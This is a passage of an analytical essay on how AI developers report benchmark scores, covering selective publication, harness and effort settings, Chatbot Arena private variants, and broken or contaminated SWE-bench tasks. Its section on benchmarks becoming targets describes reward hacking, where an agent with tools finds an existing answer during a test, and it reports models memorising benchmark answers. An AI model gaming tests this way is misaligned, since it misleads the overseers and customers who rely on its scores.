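Developers also seem to face few consequences for featuring a benchmark with known faults. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had answers that published research directly contradicted. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's announcements featuring the exam came after this report. The exam had come out in January, so this is roughly the share one would expect if developers had ignored the report.

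Buyers and sellers also lack a single agreed scale of quality. When Google announced its PaLM model, it claimed that PaLM beat other models on many language tasks, and PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU against 65% for an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002. But OpenAI's model was much better at coding and mathematics, and according to Chan, people generally came to regard it as better for most purposes. When models have different strengths, each developer can feature the tests that its own model does well on. A missing score may then mean that the model did badly, or only that the developer wants different customers.

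### A hacking score that Moonshot lowered

For some abilities, people disagree on whether a higher score is better. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the model's weights (the files needed to run it) by November 4. Most of the announcement was conventional. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* begins with a chart of 14 evaluations in coding, science and office work. It highlights a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

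The company also announced that it had made the model worse at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated environments where the model practiced tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81%, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5%. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) called this part of the announcement unusual for a model launch.

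As with other tests of dangerous abilities, a lower score probably looked better to part of Moonshot's audience. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back. According to TechInformed, government testers had found that the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A week before the release, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or search for vulnerabilities. Moonshot had good reason to show regulators that it was withholding some capabilities.

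Whether 81% looks reassuring depends on what a reader compares it with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) lists four scores on the same test.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

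The released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% failure rate of the version Moonshot kept back. But it solves almost two and a half times as many tasks as the model people could already download, which solved 33.3%. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the 33.3%, because a company that only wanted to look harmless would have left it out. The DeepSeek score also supports Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing open models to a new level of hacking ability. But Moonshot had an unusual incentive here, because a high score for its rival made its own release look safer.

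NIST, the US standards agency, had already tested Kimi K3 on a different hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, where it scored 32%. Outsiders can run ExploitBench on the new weights to see how much hacking ability rose between the two releases, but they can't measure how much the cuts reduced it, because only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%.

The case also shows that the economic argument depends on readers agreeing about which scores are better. If Moonshot had published no hacking score, a security firm that wanted help finding flaws in its own software would have feared a low score, while a regulator would have feared a high one. When readers disagree about which score would be worst, companies face no steady pressure to publish.

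OpenAI had a similar incentive when it tested whether GPT-4 would help people plan a biological weapon. It divided the work into five stages, from developing the idea to releasing the agent, and tested students and experts. Chan writes that the experts did better with GPT-4 at every stage, and that the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate tests, which made the standard for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Researchers routinely make this correction when they ask several separate questions, but Chan argues that OpenAI was asking only whether the model helped with the whole task.

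### What developers leave to outside evaluators

Since Baack and colleagues excluded model cards, their study can't show whether developers report on social harms there instead. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, did include them. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. They then scored how well each covered seven subjects:

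- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and they covered bias and environmental impact less over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

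Part of that difference comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, and a paper devoted to bias will treat bias more thoroughly than a release report that has to describe a whole model. The decline in developers' own reporting is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on this comparison. Reuel and Koyejo worked on both this study and the practitioner interviews described earlier, so the two are not fully independent.

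Outsiders can test a model for bias by using it, but they can't learn that way how much electricity its training consumed, where its training data came from, or what the company paid the people who labelled that data. Only the developer can report these things with authority. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers and found that such disclosures get low priority unless they help people adopt the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

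This suggests that the economic argument also requires buyers to care about the result. In the theory, sellers publish because silence lowers their price. If buyers would pay just as much for a model with an unknown carbon footprint, the developer loses nothing by keeping quiet, even when buyers know it has the figures and assume the worst. A legal duty may get such results published where market pressure does not.

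### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers report?

Selective publication might still do little harm to comparisons of general ability. If a model that scores well on the benchmarks in its announcement does about as well on the ones developers ignore, buyers will reach the right conclusion anyway. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) tested this and found no statistically significant sign of gaming.

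Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers can use the fit to compare two models that share no benchmarks.

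A single capability number predicts scores fairly well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the exceptions depended on the developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Developers therefore have particular strengths to advertise, but these are small compared with differences in general ability.

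To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score and once from benchmarks on which none of them had. If developers were tuning their models to the tests they report, or picking tests that overstate their models' ability, the models should look more capable in the first estimate. The researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that both sets would be about equally hard, which left 9 reported and 10 unreported benchmarks. They put the estimates on a common scale by including the same reference benchmark in both, then repeated the comparison with different reference benchmarks and averaged the results.

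The models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about eleven weeks of progress. (The paper calls it a sixth of a year, but its own figures give slightly more than a fifth.) To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. On average, about 22% of these splits produced a gap at least as large.

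This is decent evidence against the most cynical view, that published scores come mostly from gaming and would fall sharply on other tests. Eleven weeks is a small head start when successive generations of models are a year or more apart, but it matters more to a buyer choosing among the leading models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so a gap of 0.12 that benefited only some developers could easily change the order.

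The lack of a significant result is much weaker evidence that there is no gaming at all. With only 19 benchmarks, chance alone produces large gaps. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the real gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. Ho and colleagues also left out systems heavily optimized for one benchmark. That was sensible for measuring general ability, but it removed some of the systems most likely to show gaming.

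The method also cannot detect gaming that helps every model equally. In the formula, adding the same amount to every model's C on a benchmark has the same effect as subtracting that amount from the benchmark's D. Such gaming would make the reported benchmarks look easy in the fit and barely change the estimates of the models. Recht and colleagues had the same difficulty with ImageNet.

The test is better at detecting tuned models than hidden scores. It counted a benchmark as reported once any of the eight developers had published a score on it. If Google published its score and Meta withheld a bad one, the benchmark counted as reported for both. Some of the scores came from Epoch AI, the research group that led the study. Epoch AI runs several benchmarks itself, so it has results that developers may have left out. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs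 two of its five authors.

A more direct test would compare the scores a developer featured in each announcement with the scores outsiders later measured on benchmarks the announcement left out. Much of the material already exists, since Baack and colleagues have published their list of what each release featured and Epoch AI collects scores from many sources.

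## How test settings and choice among variants raise a published score

An accurate score can mislead if the developer tested its model under different conditions from those its rivals or customers use. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, while Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8%. But OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to reason through each question step by step, and the scores it showed for other models came from tests without that prompt. Chan points out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the other models, which reduces its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4.

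The effect can be far larger for agents, because the harness determines what a model remembers during a long task.

### One model, three scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares how many moves the model makes with how many people make when playing the game for the first time. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, has published some of the games and keeps others private for official tests.

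In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to figure out the game again each time. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarizes old history instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

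In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their harness, Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

| Harness used with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with the two settings on | 38.3% |
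| Schema | 95.35% |

Some of Schema's advantage may come from extra attempts. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran those with scores below 80 at a higher reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model thinks), and kept the better score. Keeping the better of two runs raises a score for the same reason that pass@k is higher than pass@1. They disclosed this rule, so readers can allow for it.

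Other models also score higher with a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test.

### The standard and adapter harnesses

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, where each model must choose what to write down in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it.

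GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared a new era based on that figure. A reader who compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the private games would attribute to the new model some of the improvement that came from the adapter. The improvement on the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

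The choice of harness also affects which company appears to be ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that harness and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which is presumably its adapter score.

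| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points on the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapter. The adapter score is more relevant to a company that builds on OpenAI's interface and turns on its memory features. The standard score is more relevant to a company that wants one simple harness for every supplier so that it can switch between them. But sharing a harness doesn't disadvantage every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to look back on their private reasoning, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them in a condition they never trained for. With the adapter, the best models now score too close to 100% for the test to separate them.

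The results table can also mislead readers because it lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. For GPT-6, that is the adapter score. For Claude Opus 5, it is the 30.16% from July, before ARC Prize began reporting adapter results, so readers who compare the two scores are comparing harnesses as well as models.

### Effort, attempts and cost

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each harness and published the cost of every run. The table shows four of the levels, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

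| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Effort made a great difference on the standard harness and very little with the adapter. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting on both, so a customer who chose a lower one to save money would have paid more. On the standard harness, the result would also have been worse. The two headline figures come from different levels, since 62.7% is the best standard score and 99.9% the best adapter score. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each test once and does not average, so nobody can tell how much of the 1.3-point gap between "high" and "max" on the adapter is luck. (The policy also caps the cost of a run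 at $10,000, which all twelve of these runs exceeded.)

Practical limits can also lower a score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had little time with the model and ran ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. GPT-6 Astra gained 8 points between high and max effort on the standard harness. If Opus 5 behaves similarly, its official score is lower than it would have been at max effort.

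The number of attempts can matter just as much, and more attempts cost more money. In December 2024, OpenAI asked for its o3 model to be tested on an earlier version of ARC-AGI at two levels of computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, which took 172 times as much computing. The higher score would not have been useful to a customer who could afford only six samples per task.

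### The launch tables of September 2026

Within one week around the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and published comparison tables, which Marie (2026) compared in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. The announced scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, were 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Taken at face value, these scores make Meta's model the best of the four at coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind.

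Those four numbers came from more than one experiment. Each developer tested its own model and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. Google and Meta explained this in their methods notes. Marie inferred that OpenAI had done the same, because its table repeats whole rows of Anthropic's figures.

Copying a competitor's published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, and may be fairer than running its model in an unfamiliar harness. But Marie warns that a new model may get the latest harness, the highest effort and a careful search for good settings, while its competitors appear with older scores from weaker setups.

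Sometimes the tables disagreed about the same model. The largest differences were on AutomationBench, another test of agents.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta's AutomationBench figures for its rivals are about twice as high as Anthropic's figures for them, so Meta wasn't simply understating its rivals' scores. A different version of the benchmark, or different tools, time limits or scoring, could account for the gap. Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables, so their ranking didn't change with the test conditions. But if someone compared Opus 5's score in one table with a rival's in the other, the difference would reflect the test setups more than the models.

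### Llama 4

A developer can also test one version of a model and release another. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, quickly reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the Maverick they tried didn't seem better than models ranked below it. They were using a different version from the one on the leaderboard, which was "optimized for conversationality".

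Some people suspected that Meta had also trained its models on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, publicly denied this and blamed the new models' uneven quality on early problems at the services running them.

By April 8 the leaderboard's operator had issued a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), criticizing Meta for not making clearer that the model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator published more than 2,000 of the votes, promised to change its policies, and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked far below the customized model.

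In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark and his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is compatible with Meta's denial, because a team can pick a different version for each test without training any of them on the answers. But it suggests that the problem went beyond one leaderboard. If each score came from whichever version did best on that test, customers could not download a single model that had earned all the scores.

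### The Leaderboard Illusion

Meta had also tried many more versions than the one that reached second place. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, which covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. A provider could see how its private variants scored and choose which one to release, while the scores of the others stayed private.

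Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few votes.

Data from Singh and colleagues support the suspicion that Arena samples some companies' models more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of the site's votes. The highest daily figure for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. A model that appears more often gets a more precise score, and its developer sees more of the questions that users ask. To test whether those questions are useful for training, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

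The operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that in 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It said it shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and that large companies tend to have several of the best. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain among human voters. That objection is sound, but the experiment still shows that the data help with similar questions.

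Arena planned to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants and to mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. It did not accept the main recommendation from Singh and colleagues, to publish the score of every variant. Arena defended this by saying that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. This answer disappointed Willison because it did not address the central complaint that a company can still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score.

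### How much the best of 27 gains from luck

Suppose that a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good, and that each score has a standard error s. Any one variant has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 1.96s above its true quality. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.975 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 50%. So it is roughly an even bet that the best score will be too high by at least 1.96s. On average,

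best score ≈ true quality + 2.0s

The developer gains this advantage without improving anything. The advantage grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56s for two to 1.54s for ten and 2.25s for fifty. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three variants per provider, which would cut the advantage to 0.85s.

On Arena's scale, s is roughly 350/√n points for a model that has n votes and wins about half of them. (This ignores ties and any uncertainty in the opponents' scores.)

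| Votes for each variant | Standard error s | Expected excess of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Arena's own simulation found an excess of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, fairly close to the 14 given by the simple formula. Singh and colleagues had published much larger figures from their own simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator's side, argues that these figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. This is correct, since a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times the random error in the table.

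Even a small excess can still change a ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the site twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance. But four other models ranked between the two entries, so a company that could pick the higher score would gain four places without having a better model.

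The excess shrinks after release because later votes played no part in the developer's choice of variant. If a variant wins with 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, an excess of 13 points falls to about 6. Arena is right that the bias fades, but a company announces its rank at launch, when the bias is largest, and reporters may not check the rank again. The provisional label addresses this problem if reporters mention it.

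Real variants also differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the true quality of the 27 variants has a standard deviation q of 8 points, and the random error s is 6 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of

√(q² + s²) = √(64 + 36) = 10 points

The best score will be about 20 points above the average variant's. If quality and error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations q and s, the share of that lead due to quality is q²/(q² + s²), or 64%. The top-scoring variant is therefore about 13 points better than the average variant, and luck adds the other 7.

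Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, and the results suggest such a mixture of chance and real improvement. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so chance alone is a less likely explanation than it was for the identical pair. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model, which is a good answer for the part of the gain that is real. But customers benefit only if the company sells them the winning variant and they want the same things as the site's voters. Meta's experimental Maverick did not meet the first condition.

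### Epoch AI's check of reported scores

The evidence that developers mostly report their scores honestly is stronger for simple tests. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
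| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, including Llama 4 Maverick's, the largest in a developer's favor. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but there would be about a one in seven chance of six or more being higher even if developers were equally likely to err in either direction. The average difference is only 0.7 points.

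The check would have detected a greatly inflated score, but a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Those margins are probably too wide, because they allow for luck in the choice of questions, and the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions. A developer could have gained a point or two from favorable settings without the check detecting it, and leading models often differ by that much.

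Epoch AI also checked only one benchmark and one model per developer, with all the models released between 2023 and 2025, and Mistral's figure came from an outside tester whose result the company had endorsed. Most importantly, the harness does little in a multiple-choice test, because the model only reads a question and picks an answer, with no tools or long history to manage. The check is therefore weak evidence about agent benchmarks, where two companies' tables could differ by 23 points on the same model.

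## What happens when a public benchmark becomes a target

Scores on a popular benchmark could become less informative even if every developer tested its models under the same conditions and published every result. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

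The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about schools in 1976. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils knew if teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value when the scores became the goal of teaching. AI developers are in much the same position as those teachers. Reiter (2025) argues in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that good design does not protect a leaderboard from this problem.

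A benchmark that becomes a target may lose only part of its value, although Strathern's wording makes the loss sound total. Ho and colleagues, for example, found that models looked only about eleven weeks more advanced on the benchmarks that developers reported than on others. How much value a benchmark loses depends on what has gone wrong.

### Four ways a score can stop tracking ability

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally. For example, SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, and many developers train their models on code from there. Benchmark publishers often add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from the training data. But ordinary open-source code has no such marker, as Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, points out in the Latent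 Space podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*.

A developer can also train a model on thousands of tasks in the same format as the benchmark's, without using the benchmark's own tasks. This is usually deliberate but not necessarily dishonest, since a developer that wants its model to repair software has good reason to train it on repair tasks. The score is misleading if the model improves more on the benchmark's style of task than on the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Chatbot Arena data, its win rate on a similar test roughly doubled. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this kind of training, because the developer only needs to know what the questions look like.

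An agent with access to tools may find an existing answer during the test, even if the developer did not intend it. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and a copied answer passes just as an original one does. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend.

Finally, the grading may be faulty. The benchmark's builders introduce these errors at the start, whether or not anyone treats the score as a target, but the errors matter more as scores rise. If the best model solves 20% of the tasks, most of its failures are probably due to its own limitations. At 80%, a large share of the remaining failures may come from bad tests, and developers who keep trying to raise the score would then be working on the wrong thing. Glaese said that SWE-bench Verified had begun to measure how well an agent could guess the name of a function.

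### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench could mark valid solutions as wrong, according to the company's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500.

In the six months to early 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. It had run its o3 model 64 times on every task, and it selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

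The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 tasks, the tests required a detail that was missing from the task description. One set of tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. One change to a mathematics library had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the AI system received a description of only one. The remaining seven tasks had other kinds of faults.

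The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could fairly solve them and every other task was sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best published score. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original creators were more optimistic and thought the benchmark would remain useful until scores reached 87% to 95%.

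OpenAI discovered the contamination because its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

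The company then tested whether models from three developers remembered the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 had the correct fix and might give it away, one judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and a second checked the strongest cases for leaks.

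All three models could recall some tasks in detail. Given a few words of the user's report, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to Django's login function from the example task described earlier. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a task's description and fix when given little more than the task's ID.

This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it. OpenAI published a few striking examples rather than a count of the tasks each model remembered. Remembering an answer and knowing a subject also overlap. A programmer who works with Django every day might remember the `edit_only` setting too, and a customer would consider that expertise.

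### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with larger tasks in several programming languages. Its designers had tried to prevent contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale expected these licenses to discourage companies from training on the code. It also bought access to the private code of 18 startups for another 276 tasks, and kept 858 more for its own use.

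At launch, GPT-5 scored about 23% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones. The difference may be a sign of contamination, but the startups' code may also have been harder to work with.

OpenAI's recall test turned up only rare and mild signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but the company did not audit the benchmark's tests before recommending it. Others also switched to it, including the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the new benchmark on its public dashboard.

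The top score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise probably came from changes in test settings. The 23.3% was GPT-5's launch score, but Scale Labs now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Some results on its page come from runs with a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, while others had no cost cap and allowed up to 250 turns. If the settings explain GPT-5's 18.5-point gain, they also explain about a third of the 57-point rise.

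In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

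Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the other 445. Because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, it may have been better at flagging tests that were too strict than tests that accepted bad work.

### Faulty tests can raise or lower a score

An overly strict test lowers a score by failing correct work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a system that followed the instructions failed. An overly lenient test raises a score by passing incomplete repairs, and the engineers in OpenAI's audit judged that 9.4% of Pro's public tasks had tests that checked too little.

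The top score must include passes on some of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. The model may have passed them because the tests were lenient, because it guessed what strict tests required, or because it had memorized the answers.

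Another audit estimated how often Pro's tests made each kind of mistake. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes how Datacurve, a data company, drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt them, and used an AI judge to decide whether each repair really worked. The tests failed 24% of the correct repairs and passed 8.5% of the wrong ones. If a system truly solves a share p of the tasks, its expected score is then

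score = 0.76 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p)

| Tasks truly solved | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 26% | 26% |
| 60% | 49% |
| 100% | 76% |

Errors at these rates would make weak systems look better than they are and strong systems look worse. They would also shrink the differences between systems, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as less than 7.

The estimate is rough because it depends on 30 tasks and an AI judge that can make mistakes. Datacurve also had a reason to find fault with Pro because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. The actual top score of 80.3% is higher than the 76% a perfect programmer would get under this formula, so either the estimated error rates are too high or the best models sometimes pass for reasons other than programming skill.

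### Cursor's study of retrieved answers

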